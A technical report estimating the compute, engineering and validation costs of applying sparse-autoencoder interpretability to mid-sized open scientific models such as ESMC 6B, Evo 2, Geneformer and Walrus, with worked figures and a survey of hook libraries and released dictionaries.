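# What mechanistic interpretability costs on mid-sized open scientific models: compute, engineering and validation

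## What an interpretability project on a scientific model involves

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of the numbers it computes between input and output and the weights that turn one set of numbers into the next. The field developed around the safety of large AI models, as *From Observation to Insight* (2026) recounts, and researchers have since applied its methods to networks trained on proteins, genomes, cells and physical simulations. They hope that a network that predicts nature well has learned some regularity of nature that a person could extract. One protein project, *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), describes this goal in its abstract as "studying the model to study the biology".

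An interpretability project has to pick a narrow question. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mechanistic explanation always concerns one behaviour over one set of examples. "How does this protein model work?" is too broad, but a team could answer "Which internal quantities does it use to fill in a missing amino acid at a zinc-binding site in bacterial enzymes?" The textbook also requires the researcher to propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and then change those variables inside the running network to see whether the predictions hold. Much of the expense comes from this last step, which can't be done from the model's outputs alone.

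### Which models count

In this report, a mid-sized open scientific model has downloadable weights, between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and mainly scientific training data. This is a working definition, since the field has no agreed one and the size limits don't mark any special change in a network. The upper limit is based on hardware. At two bytes per parameter, 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Below 100 million parameters, compute costs so little that it hardly affects the decision to start a project.

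ESMC 6B, from the biomedical research organisation Biohub, falls well inside the range. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence as input and was trained to predict amino acids that had been masked. Its training data contained about 2.8 billion protein sequences (Biohub, 2026). The model card, Biohub's *ESMC*, lists 6 billion parameters for this version and 300 million and 600 million for two smaller ones, which also qualify.

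Evo 2 reads DNA one base at a time and predicts the next base. Its developers list versions with 1, 7, 20 and 40 billion parameters on PyPI's *Evo 2* page, and note that the largest, which is outside the range covered here, needs several H100s. Geneformer takes a single cell as a list of genes, ranked by how strongly the cell expresses each gene relative to its usual level in the training data. Its developers offer versions with 10, 104 and 316 million parameters on Hugging Face's *Geneformer* page, with the largest as the default. The 10-million version is too small to count here.

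Two physics models are on the list more for their inputs than their sizes. Walrus, from the research group Polymathic, emulates continuum dynamics, the motion of fluids and similar media. *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, by Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, examines one of its layers. PolarBERT takes events from IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, and *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) comes with public code, checkpoints and several trained dictionaries. Neither model's inputs are written in an alphabet, as protein and DNA sequences are, and this matters a good deal when researchers have to label the features they find.

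### What the network computes on the way

All of these models split their input into tokens. A token is one amino acid in ESMC, one base in Evo 2 and one gene in Geneformer. At each layer, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called an activation. ESMC 6B has 80 layers and each activation has 2,560 entries, so one pass over a protein of 300 amino acids produces 300 × 2,560 × 80 numbers, or about 61 million.

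In a transformer, the architecture behind ESMC and Geneformer, the layers do not start afresh each time. Each one reads the current vector and adds something to it:

vector after layer n = vector before layer n + what layer n contributes

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It is a convenient place to look because it carries everything that earlier layers have computed and later layers still need, which also means it holds a lot of information at once.

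The entries of an activation, like the units inside a layer, are loosely called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read an activation one entry at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes this to superposition, in which the network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts by giving each its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then changes whenever any of the three concepts is present, so a label for that neuron alone would be wrong most of the time.

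The information can still be recovered. If only the first concept is present, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the right answer. If the first two concepts occur together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. Packing therefore works well as long as few concepts occur at once. Most scientific concepts are rare in this sense. For example, a typical residue is not in a zinc-binding site. A space with 2,560 dimensions can hold far more than 2,560 directions that barely interfere with each other.

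### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, set out its general form: an encoder, a decoder and a loss. With the TopK encoder, which Biohub uses for ESMC, the usual equations are:

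encode: z = TopK(W(h − b) + c)

decode: ĥ = b + Dz

Here h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction. The vector z has one entry for each item in the dictionary, and these items are the latents. W, D, b and c are numbers that training adjusts. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and the corresponding entry of z is the amount of that direction in the activation. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets all the others to zero. Training then minimises, on average over many tokens:

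loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second term, Ω is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and λ sets its weight. A TopK encoder fixes the number of active latents, so it does not need the penalty. Researchers often report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the activations.

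This loss measures how sparse and accurate a dictionary is, but not whether its directions are intelligible. Researchers hope that sparse and accurate directions will also be intelligible, and experiments have shown this to be at least partly true. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, the predecessor of ESMC, and found up to 2,548 latents per layer that correlated strongly with up to 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Such a correlation is a good reason to examine a latent, but it does not establish that the model uses that latent.

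The two main settings, k and the dictionary size, also affect what a team will find. Biohub's overview card for its released dictionaries, *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the example of a small dictionary that may have one latent for all metal-binding sites, where a larger one has separate latents for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Neither number of latents is the correct one. A poor choice of k can do more damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known underlying features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k at 20 and only 23.4% with k at 50. A team cannot run that check on real activations, because the true features are unknown, and a dictionary with a good reconstruction score may still separate the features badly. That is one reason to budget for more than one training run.

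### The stages, in order

The team first loads the model's weights, reproduces a known output to check the installation, and attaches hooks, which are pieces of code that read or change an activation while the model runs. Biohub's code for ESMC returns every layer's activations on request, which is unusually convenient. For an architecture without such support, the team has to write the hooks itself.

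Next the team needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For ESMC it can download one, because Biohub has released SAEs for every layer. Otherwise it has to run the model over a large sample of data to collect activations, then train an SAE on them. These two jobs have very different hardware requirements.

The third stage traces which latents, in which layers, bring about a particular output. An SAE on the residual stream shows what is present at one point in the network but doesn't explain how it got there. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw this distinction between SAEs and transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that imitates what one component of the model does to its input. A team that wants to find a circuit, a connected set of parts that carries out a behaviour, should therefore choose its type of dictionary before training one. Many projects skip this stage and stop at a list of named latents,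 which may be all a biologist wants.

In the next stage, researchers name the latents. They look at the inputs that activate a latent most, compare them with annotated databases, and write a description, which a language model increasingly drafts. A latent with a proposed meaning is called a feature. The name is still a hypothesis, and the fifth stage tests it computationally. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for this stage. A label has weak support if it rests on a few selected examples, and much better support if it predicts the latent's activity on unseen inputs, including near misses where the latent should be inactive. Testing the latent's causal role requires an intervention, in which researchers change the latent, keep everything else as fixed as possible, and check whether the output changes as the name implies.

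The last stage is to test the finding against nature, by experiment or with observations that were not used to train the model. Work in the earlier stages cannot replace this test. *From Observation to Insight* reports mixed results so far, encouraging for protein models and more cautionary for the cell models Geneformer and scGPT. It attributes the difficulty to the method itself, because interpretability explains the model, and the model can be wrong about the world. A feature may be real, correctly named and causally important inside the network, yet correspond to an artefact of how laboratories collect sequences.

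Real projects repeat some of these stages, so a budget that covers each stage only once is too small. For example, if a feature's name fails its test, the team may go back and retrain the dictionary with a different k or on a different layer.

### Three units of cost

Compute comes first, because it is the easiest to calculate. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or one addition. When a token passes through the network, each weight multiplies one number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations, hence the standard rule:

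FLOP for a forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training costs about three times as much per token, since working out the corrections to the weights takes roughly twice the effort of the forward pass. The published figures for ESMC allow a check. MultiMolecule's *ESMC-6B*, a third-party version of the model, has an exact count of 6.35 billion parameters, and EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, the model's original web page, gives 6.2 trillion training tokens. Six times the product is 2.36 × 10²³ FLOP. EvolutionaryScale and Biohub's model card both give 2.37 × 10²³. (The revised web page, Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, has 1.26 × 10²² for all three model sizes. That figure fits only the smallest and looks like a copying slip.)

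The rule is close enough for budgeting, but it leaves out the computation that compares positions with one another in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the input. MultiMolecule lists 6,716 billion FLOP for one pass of the 6B model. The rule gives 6,504 billion for 512 residues, and the attention term for that length accounts for almost exactly the difference, about 3%. At ESMC's maximum length of 2,048 tokens, the shortfall would be about 13%.

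Converting FLOP into time requires the hardware's speed in practice. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common for these models, but no real program reaches it. All the estimates here assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, around 40% of the peak. This is realistic for long, full batches but optimistic for a first script that pads short sequences to equal length or waits for data from disk, and a careless pipeline could easily run several times slower. At the assumed speed, one GPU-hour (one H100 for one hour) delivers 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough to run about 113 million residues through ESMC 6B.

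The time a model takes to process a protein, a cell or a stretch of DNA depends as much on the number of tokens as on the size of the model. At this speed, ESMC 6B takes about 10 milliseconds for a 300-residue protein. The 316-million-parameter version of Geneformer is twenty times smaller, but it still takes about 6 milliseconds for a cell with the full 4,096 genes. The 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 accepts up to a million bases at once, and an input that long would take at least 35 seconds.

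H100 rental prices vary by provider, contract length and month, so GPU-hours are a more stable unit than dollars. Where a dollar figure is useful, the estimates assume a round $3 per H100-hour. Readers with an actual quote can scale the dollar costs of compute in proportion.

The second unit is storage. An activation from ESMC 6B has 2,560 entries and takes up 5,120 bytes at two bytes per entry. Storing activations for a hundred million residues takes about half a terabyte for one layer and about 41 terabytes for all 80. Disk space is cheap by the month, but moving that much data fast enough to keep the GPU busy is a separate engineering problem.

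People's time is the third, and the hardest to estimate, because it depends on who is doing the work and how much of it somebody has done before. At five minutes per latent, naming all 16,384 latents in a dictionary takes one person 1,365 hours, or 34 working weeks. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald had more than 20,000 latents on Walrus, and used enstrophy (a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls) to decide which to look at first. If a researcher costs an employer $4,000 a week, again an assumption, one week of work costs as much as about 1,300 H100-hours. Spending a week of staff time to save a hundred GPU-hours is therefore usually a bad plan on models of this size.

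### The running example

One case makes the costs comparable from stage to stage: a sparse autoencoder on layer 60 of ESMC 6B, built from scratch.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 6.35 billion | MultiMolecule |
| Layers and width | 80 layers, 2,560 entries | Biohub |
| Position of the SAE | Residual stream at layer 60 | Biohub |
| Dictionary size | 16,384 latents | Biohub |
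| Active latents per residue (k) | 64 | Biohub |
| SAE parameters | 84 million | 2 × 2,560 × 16,384 |
| Training sample | 500 million residues | Assumption |

The design copies a dictionary that Biohub has already released, so that a team can compare the cost of building it with the cost of downloading it. Biohub also studied this dictionary more closely than any other in its collection and published descriptions of its latents. Layer 60 is three quarters of the way through the network, a depth Biohub chose after its analyses showed that representations there were often useful for the widest range of downstream tasks.

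The sample size of 500 million residues does not come from Biohub. It is less than 0.01% of the number of tokens ESMC was trained on, though the SAE also has only 1.3% as many parameters as ESMC. A more useful check is how often each latent is active in the sample. With 64 active latents per residue, the sample produces 32 billion activations, or about 2 million for the average latent. A latent a thousand times rarer than average would still be active about 2,000 times. One a million times rarer would be active only about twice, so a team looking for something that rare would have to choose its proteins deliberately or use a much larger sample.

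## Opening the model: access, hooks and custom code

Before analysis can start, a researcher needs a program that runs the model on a protein, genome or simulated fluid and returns its activations, each matched to the residue, base, gene or grid cell it describes. Nearly all of this code already exists for well-known text models. How much a researcher must write for a scientific model depends mostly on how its developers released it, and hardly at all on its size.

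### From weights to labelled activations

A few lines of Python are now enough to download and run ESMC 6B, which was added to Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code, on 19 August 2026. But the software is still changing. Biohub's Transformers page documents the library's development version, and the instructions in Biohub's code repository for the project, *A world model of protein biology*, use one fixed commit (a saved state of the code). A team should record which version it used, since a later one could rename a layer and break the hooks that use its name.

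The next step is to reproduce a published result. Biohub's page gives two small examples. In the first, twenty amino acids become 22 token numbers. In the second, the 300-million-parameter model returns a 12 by 960 array for a ten-residue peptide. These check the tokenizer and the array shapes, but a model with random weights would pass too. It is easy to leave the weights random by mistake, because building the model from its configuration alone doesn't load the trained ones. So the team also needs to reproduce a number that depends on training, such as a published benchmark score. For ESMC, it takes less work to run one protein through both Biohub's version and MultiMolecule's and compare the predictions.

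Then come the hooks. PyTorch, the programming library behind most of these models, builds a network from nested modules, and a researcher can attach a function to any of them. Each time the module runs, PyTorch passes its inputs and output to that function, and any value the function returns replaces the output. Reading one layer this way takes about five lines of code, but several things can go wrong:

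- The layer may be off by one. The list of hidden states for ESMC 6B starts with the output of the embedding step, so it has 81 entries, and entry 60 is the output of the sixtieth layer. PyTorch numbers the layers from zero, so a hook on layer 60 returns the output of the sixty-first. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, and nothing will look wrong. A team that wants to match Biohub's dictionary for layer 60 can run it on both and keep the one it reconstructs better.
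- The hook may never run. PyTorch triggers hooks when a program calls the module itself. If the program calls the module's forward function directly, PyTorch silently skips them.
- The quantity may not exist. Fast attention code never writes out the table of how strongly each position attends to every other. Slower code does, but for a protein of the maximum length that table takes up 336 megabytes per layer in ESMC 6B, or 27 gigabytes for all 80 layers.

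Some of the worst errors come from matching activations to the wrong residues. ESMC's tokenizer adds a start token and an end token, so ten residues give twelve positions. The start token takes position 0, which puts residue 1 at position 1. Protein databases also number residues from one, but Python indexes the sequence string from zero. If a script confuses the two, a latent that is active on a zinc-binding cysteine will appear to be active on the residue next to it, and the later comparison with databases will fail with no obvious cause. The script also has to drop the padding added to shorter proteins in a batch.

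A simple way to check that vector positions match the right residues is to change one residue, run both versions, and compare the vectors before the first layer, where no information has yet moved between positions. They should differ only at the expected position. The same test works for a base in Evo 2 or a grid cell in a physics model.

Last, the team checks that adding hooks hasn't changed the model. With hooks that only read, the output should match the original exactly on the same hardware and batch. It should also match when a hook replaces an activation with a copy of itself. When the hook sets the activation to zero, the output should change. If it doesn't, the hook is in a place that the model doesn't use. It also helps to run the same input twice, because any difference suggests that dropout, the random deletion of values during training, is still switched on.

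The outputs of two implementations will not match to the last digit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, each rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%, and these errors build up over 80 layers. Comparing implementations in 32-bit arithmetic is better, and the weights of ESMC 6B still fit on one H100 at that precision, taking up about 25 gigabytes.

### The hook libraries

Plain PyTorch hooks are enough for reading and changing the residual stream. Libraries save work when a project needs many interventions or needs values computed inside a layer.

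NDIF's *nnsight* (version 0.6.2), from a team at Northeastern University, works on any PyTorch model. The researcher writes an intervention as ordinary code, which nnsight runs in a separate thread. The thread pauses at each activation until the model has computed it, so the code must read activations in the order the model produces them. Reading layer 5 before layer 2, for example, causes an error.

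nnsight's most useful feature for scientific models is source tracing, which can rewrite a module's forward function so that each operation inside it can be read or changed. A plain hook reaches only a module's inputs and outputs, so it misses any step written as a bare function inside the module. This matters for research code because its developers rarely had interpretability in mind when they divided it into modules.

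NDIF also runs models on its own servers for outside researchers, who send the intervention and receive the saved activations. Researchers can use only the models NDIF hosts, and its documentation uses a Llama text model as the example. The service is most useful for models too large for a laboratory's own hardware, so a team with a 6-billion-parameter protein model and one H100 has little need for it.

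TransformerLens instead gives the parts of every model the same names, so that analysis code written for one model runs on another. Until this year, its developers did this by rewriting each architecture inside the library, which took a lot of work and could introduce a bug wherever the rewrite differed from the original. In April, Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library now keeps the Hugging Face code and wraps it in an adapter, a file that maps the model's own modules to the standard names. The release covered 48 architectures, up from roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0, and the figure on the project page is now more than 50.

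The new design also changed the activations that researchers get by default. The old loader merged the scaling in the normalisation layers into neighbouring weights and centred some of the resulting weights, which changes the activations but in principle not the predictions. The new loader leaves the weights unchanged by default. A dictionary trained on activations from the old loader will therefore fit badly on those from the new one unless the researcher switches on the compatibility mode.

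Transformers added ESMC after the April release, so a team that wants to use it in TransformerLens will probably have to write the adapter. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires an adapter to define the model's settings, the mapping from its modules to the standard names, and any reshaping of the weights. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains that researchers can keep the adapter in a separate package if the model has a Hugging Face configuration file with a matching architecture name. Many scientific models lack such a file, though ESMC has one.

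SAELens is a library for sparse autoencoders. Its autoencoders are ordinary PyTorch modules and, according to its documentation, accept activations from any source as long as the vectors have the right length. But the ready-made training program, according to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, needs a dataset hosted on Hugging Face and either a model from TransformerLens or a Hugging Face causal language model, which predicts each token from those before it. Version 6 separated the autoencoders from the training program so that researchers could train on other kinds of model, such as vision models. A team working on ESMC can therefore keep the autoencoder and the training code, and write its own code to supply the activations.

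| Route | Version | Works with | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Part of PyTorch | Any PyTorch model | The quantity enters or leaves a module |
| nnsight | 0.6.2 | Any PyTorch model; hosted models remotely | The code reads activations in the order of computation |
| TransformerLens | 3.0 | Hugging Face models that have an adapter | The model is built roughly like a text transformer |
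| SAELens, autoencoders | 6 | Any activations | The vector length matches |
| SAELens, training program | 6 | Causal language models | Text-like data on Hugging Face |

All these tools slow the model down to some extent. *vLLM-Lens* describes a tool for extracting activations inside vLLM, a fast engine for running language models. On text models, the tool ran about 20% slower than vLLM alone. A slowdown like that costs a few dollars in the running example, so speed is a poor reason to choose one library over another at this scale.

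### Where scientific models break the assumptions

Evo 2 combines convolution and attention layers. An attention layer computes a table of which positions read from which, and many published methods for text models start from that table. A convolution layer has no such table because it moves information along the DNA with a learned filter. Hooks on the residual stream still work, but most layers have no attention patterns to extract.

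The nearest precedent in TransformerLens is its support for Mamba, another family of models that does without attention. For Mamba-2, the library's developers wrote a function that computes an equivalent attention table from the layer's internal quantities. Someone would have to derive and code an equivalent for Evo 2's convolutions. The TransformerLens project page lists Mamba support as experimental, even though the outputs match the originals bit for bit and 81 tests cover the two Mamba adapters. The library's general test suite doesn't cover Mamba, because the suite makes "transformer-shaped assumptions" about names and normalisation. Evo 2 is also harder to support because its developers distribute it as a separate package, outside the standard Transformers classes.

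ESMC is difficult to work with because it uses context from both directions. Transformers registers it for masked prediction, classification and plain encoding but not as a causal model, so the SAELens training program cannot load it in the documented way. A new loader solves that. Getting fair predictions is a deeper problem. A causal model gives one for every position in a single pass, because no position has access to its own answer. In ESMC, each position has access to its own residue unless that residue is masked, so the output there may be little more than a copy. To get a fair prediction for each of 300 residues, a team has to mask them one at a time and run 300 passes. At 10 milliseconds each, that takes three seconds per protein, or 50 minutes for a thousand proteins. The team also has to decide whether to collect activations from masked or unmasked sequences, because the same residue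 will have different activations in each.

Geneformer orders its input by each cell's gene ranking, so position 7 holds whichever gene ranks seventh in that cell. Averaging activations at that position mixes thousands of genes and is meaningless, so the script has to save the gene's identity with every activation. Deleting a gene to simulate a knockout also moves every lower-ranked gene up by one position, and part of the change in output may come from this shift alone. A control that deletes an unrelated gene of similar rank would help to separate the two effects. Hooks are not a major problem because Geneformer belongs to the BERT family of masked transformers, for which TransformerLens has an adapter. TransformerLens' commit log (the dated record of changes to its code) records an exact match on a tiny chemistry model loaded through that adapter.

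In physics models such as Walrus, each token covers a patch of a grid. If a model cuts a field of 512 by 512 cells into patches of 16 by 16, it produces 32 rows of 32 tokens. Token 500 (counting from zero) is then in row 15 and column 20 of the patches, and covers rows 240–255 and columns 320–335 of the cells. A latent that is active on that token could be responding to anything in those 256 cells. To compare the latent with a physical quantity such as enstrophy, the team must average that quantity over the same patch, at the right time step, and undo any rescaling the model applied to its inputs.

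Text tools are little help here because they take words as input and return word probabilities. The generic wrapper in nnsight accepts any array of numbers, so it is the easier choice. TransformerLens is starting to move beyond text too. A recent commit log entry records checks on vision and audio transformers, which also cut their input into patches.

### NVIDIA's package for biological models

BioNeMo, NVIDIA's open collection of code for biological models, now includes a sparse autoencoder package that doesn't depend on any one model. *Add interpretability subdir with sae* (jwilber, 2026), a code change an NVIDIA developer proposed in March, moved the company's interpretability code into the repository's "bionemo-recipes" folder. The change put the general package, "sae", in one place and added a separate recipe for each model. The first two were for ESM-2 and for CodonFM, which reads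 genes in codons, units of three bases.

A later recipe covers the 1-billion-parameter Evo 2. Its script converts the weights, runs Evo 2 to collect activations, rewrites these as Parquet files (a common format for large tables), and trains the autoencoder on the files. The package avoids the architecture problem because its general code works only on a table of numbers, whether convolution or attention produced them. The same design should suit ESMC, which has no recipe among these three, and probably physics models too.

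The package is young. The Evo 2 recipe is at version 0.1.0, and its configuration file contains the comment "No package code lives here yet". The recipe consists of scripts that call the shared package, and users must first build a separate Evo 2 installation. In *BioNeMo Recipes*, the documentation for the collection, NVIDIA lists autoencoder training under research tools and workflows, and states that recipes are not installable packages and "serve as reference implementations that users can adapt for their own research". A team should budget for that adaptation and not expect a supported product.

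### How long the work takes

Hardly anyone publishes the hours they spend on this stage, so the evidence is indirect. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a grant request for the new TransformerLens design, describes "a lot of work" to reimplement and verify each added architecture. The redesign took more than a year. But TransformerLens has to work for thousands of models, and a team with one model needs far less work. NVIDIA's main script for Evo 2 is only 116 lines long, though it relies on much more code elsewhere.

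Writing code to collect activations and train autoencoders is only part of the work. In a small personal project, a developer added such code for ESMC to a third-party copy of EvolutionaryScale's repository, with a choice of layers and two kinds of sparsity. According to the project's description, the work on the results "hasn't been done".

The table below gives planning estimates, in working days, for a researcher who knows PyTorch but is new to the model. The estimates are based on the tasks described above, not on any measured project, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

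| Task | ESMC 6B | Geneformer 316M | Evo 2 7B | Walrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the model and reproduce an output | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Place hooks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Match activations to the data | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Check outputs and write tests | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Cost at $4,000 a week | $2,800 | $3,600 | $6,400 | $8,800 |

The running example therefore starts with about $2,800 of staff time. Ten H100-hours would be generous for the tests, and they add $30.

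Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, probably reduce some of these figures a lot. The best evidence is again in TransformerLens' commit log, where one batch of changes added more than 25 adapters, each with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as co-author. Adapters suit agents well because they have a clear test of success, which is whether the wrapped model gives the same output as the original. These comparisons also exposed serious bugs in the library's existing code. For the text model ERNIE 4.5, the library rotated pairs of numbers in the wrong order when encoding positions, which made output scores wrong by as much as 13.6. An error of that size in one score changes the odds between two answers by a factor of about 800,000. Another bug left dropout on outside training, so the same input could give different outputs.

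Many of the comparisons in the log used tiny versions of a model, some with random weights, and the log lists several full-sized versions as still awaiting verification on larger hardware. A scientific team should repeat the comparison on the exact weights it plans to study.

Coding agents also need documentation, and tool developers now write it for them. NDIF supplies instructions for using nnsight that load directly into Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft a new TransformerLens adapter from a model's Hugging Face name.

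Agents are less dependable where no automatic test exists. A script that assigns every activation to the neighbouring residue still passes all the output comparisons, because the model itself runs correctly. An agent can write the one-residue test described earlier, but somebody has to know it is needed. The difficulty grows as the work moves from writing code to drawing conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents worked on research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are not many, but they suggest an agent will save days at this stage and much less time in the stages where researchers decide what a latent means.

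### What to reuse, adapt and build

A team can reuse the model's own code and weights, the hook mechanism in PyTorch or nnsight, and the autoencoder classes in SAELens or NVIDIA's package. None of these depends on the kind of data. ESMC 6B's built-in list of hidden states is enough for collecting activations, and a few plain hooks are enough for interventions.

The code that supplies activations needs adapting. For a protein or DNA model, NVIDIA's recipes for ESM-2 and Evo 2 are the closest starting points, and changing one will probably take less time than modifying the SAELens training program to fit a masked model. A TransformerLens adapter is worth writing if the team plans to trace circuits through individual attention heads or run the same analysis on several models, but otherwise it adds work without providing more information.

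The team must write and test the code that links token positions to the scientific data. For proteins, this takes a page of code. For cells represented as ranked lists of genes, or for simulated fluids, it is a small separate project. Someone who knows the data should do it, because most of the possible mistakes are scientific and no software test would catch them.

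## Using dictionaries that others have released

Before budgeting for a sparse autoencoder, a team should check whether somebody has already trained one for its model. A suitable dictionary lets the team skip collecting activations and training an autoencoder, and start work on the latents. Whether a dictionary is suitable depends on the exact model, layer and data that its developers used. A dictionary released without descriptions or a clear licence leaves the team with more to do.

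### The ESMC release

Biohub released its protein project on 27 May 2026, including several hundred dictionaries for the three ESMC models. The dictionaries all use TopK, and Biohub sorts them into three families.

The first has one dictionary for each layer's hidden states (the residual stream). The three models have 30, 36 and 80 layers, so there are 146 dictionaries in total. Each dictionary has 16,384 latents, with 64 active per residue.

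Another 146 dictionaries cover the outputs of each layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. Biohub took these outputs before the layer adds them to the residual stream, and gave each dictionary 131,072 latents. A hidden-state dictionary at layer 60 can still show a binding site that ESMC detected at layer 20, but an MLP dictionary at layer 60 shows only what that layer's MLP adds. Unlike transcoders, these dictionaries don't show how the MLP computes its output.

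For the last family, Biohub chose one layer of each model (layers 23, 27 and 60, in order of model size) and trained a dictionary for every combination of six values of k (16 to 512) and five dictionary sizes (8,192 to 131,072). That gives 30 dictionaries per model, or 90 in all.

Few teams will want to download all the dictionaries for ESMC 6B. The 80 hidden-state dictionaries have 6.7 billion parameters in total, slightly more than ESMC 6B itself. The 80 MLP dictionaries have about 54 billion, which take up 107 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Biohub's loading code accepts a list of layers, so a team can download layer 60 alone.

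The 30 dictionaries at layer 60 are most useful for checking a result. A team that finds a zinc-binding latent at k = 64 can look for it at k = 32 and k = 128, or see whether it splits into several latents in a larger dictionary. Anyone training their own would need a separate training run for each setting. One pass through ESMC 6B provides the activations for all 30, and running their encoders adds only about 60% to the computation.

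Only one dictionary in the release, the one the running example copies, has descriptions of its latents. AI agents wrote the descriptions, which are available through Biohub's website or API. The latents in the other dictionaries are only numbered, so a team has to name them itself.

The file names could lead a team to attach descriptions to the wrong dictionary. Two files cover layer 60 of ESMC 6B with the running example's settings, one in the every-layer family and one in the single-layer family. The descriptions belong to the single-layer file, but the sample code on Biohub's card loads the every-layer one. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how features change when a text model learns to handle images, notes that the interpretability of SAEs can vary between training runs. If the two files came from separate runs, latent 500 in one would be unrelated to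 latent 500 in the other. Comparing the weights takes a minute, and a team should do it before attaching any descriptions.

The same dictionary is also the only one with public normalisation statistics. Raw activations are hard to compare because one latent may typically reach 2 and another 40. Biohub ran the dictionary on every protein in UniRef90, a large database of protein sequences with near-duplicates grouped together, and recorded two numbers for each latent: its highest activation and the number of proteins in which it was active. The normalised value is:

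normalised activation = (activation / maximum) × log(N / f)

Here N is the total number of proteins and f is the number in which the latent was active. The logarithm gives more weight to rare latents. When both are at half their maximum activation, a latent active in one protein in a thousand scores about ten times as high as one active in every second protein. This weighting helps identify what is distinctive about a protein, but it would be the wrong scale for measuring how much a latent contributes to the model's output.

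Biohub released the models under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The instructions in its repository cover running the dictionaries but not training them. Five of the dictionaries also run on Biohub's platform, so a team can use them without a GPU. The platform restricts keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens and toxins, so a laboratory that studies venom, for example, may need to request wider access or run the weights locally.

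### ESM Atlas

Biohub has also applied the dictionary described above to most public protein sequences. Its *ESM Atlas* contains SAE features for about 6.8 billion proteins and predicted structures for about 1.1 billion, and groups the proteins into 7.7 million clusters with similar features. Amazon hosts the data, but anyone can download it without an Amazon account.

Assuming an average of 300 residues per protein, running ESMC 6B over that many proteins would take about 18,000 H100-hours, or $54,000. A team interested in known proteins can look up the features instead of paying to compute them at that scale. Most of the data has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which requires only attribution. The "Sequences" and "All Data" sets include third-party material and have a share-alike licence, so a company that plans to publish an adapted version should check which set it started from.

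Biohub chose the dictionary size of 16,384 features before training, although its announcement of the webinar *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes the project as having found 16,384 features that organise protein biology. The clusters in the Atlas also depend on this choice. Two proteins in the same cluster have similar ESMC representations when described with this dictionary, which is a good reason to compare them but doesn't prove that they have the same function.

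### Dictionaries for ESM-2 and Evo 2

The other releases are much smaller.

| Release | Model | Layers | Latents | Licence | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC, hidden states | 300M, 600M, 6B | All | 16,384 | MIT | Not in the instructions |
| ESMC, MLP outputs | 300M, 600M, 6B | All | 131,072 | MIT | Not in the instructions |
| ESMC, varied settings | 300M, 600M, 6B | 23, 27, 60 | 8,192 to 131,072 | MIT | Not in the instructions |
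| InterPLM | ESM-2 650M | 1, 9, 18, 24, 30, 33 | 10,240 | Not stated in the card's text | Yes |
| InterProt | ESM-2 650M | 24 and others | 4,096 at layer 24 | Not stated in the card's text | Project code released |
| Evo 2 | 7B | 26 | 32,768 | Not stated in the card's text | None with the weights |

*Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)*, from Simon and Zou's InterPLM project, provides each dictionary in two forms, one with raw activations and one scaled so that each latent's highest value in Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed proteins, is 1. InterPLM also has dictionaries for all six layers of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, which is too small to count as mid-sized here but useful for testing a pipeline on a laptop. Simon and Zou's paper gives the dictionary size as 10,420, while InterPLM's *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (8M)* gives 10,240. The paper's figure is probably a typo, since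 10,240 is exactly 32 times the model's width of 320.

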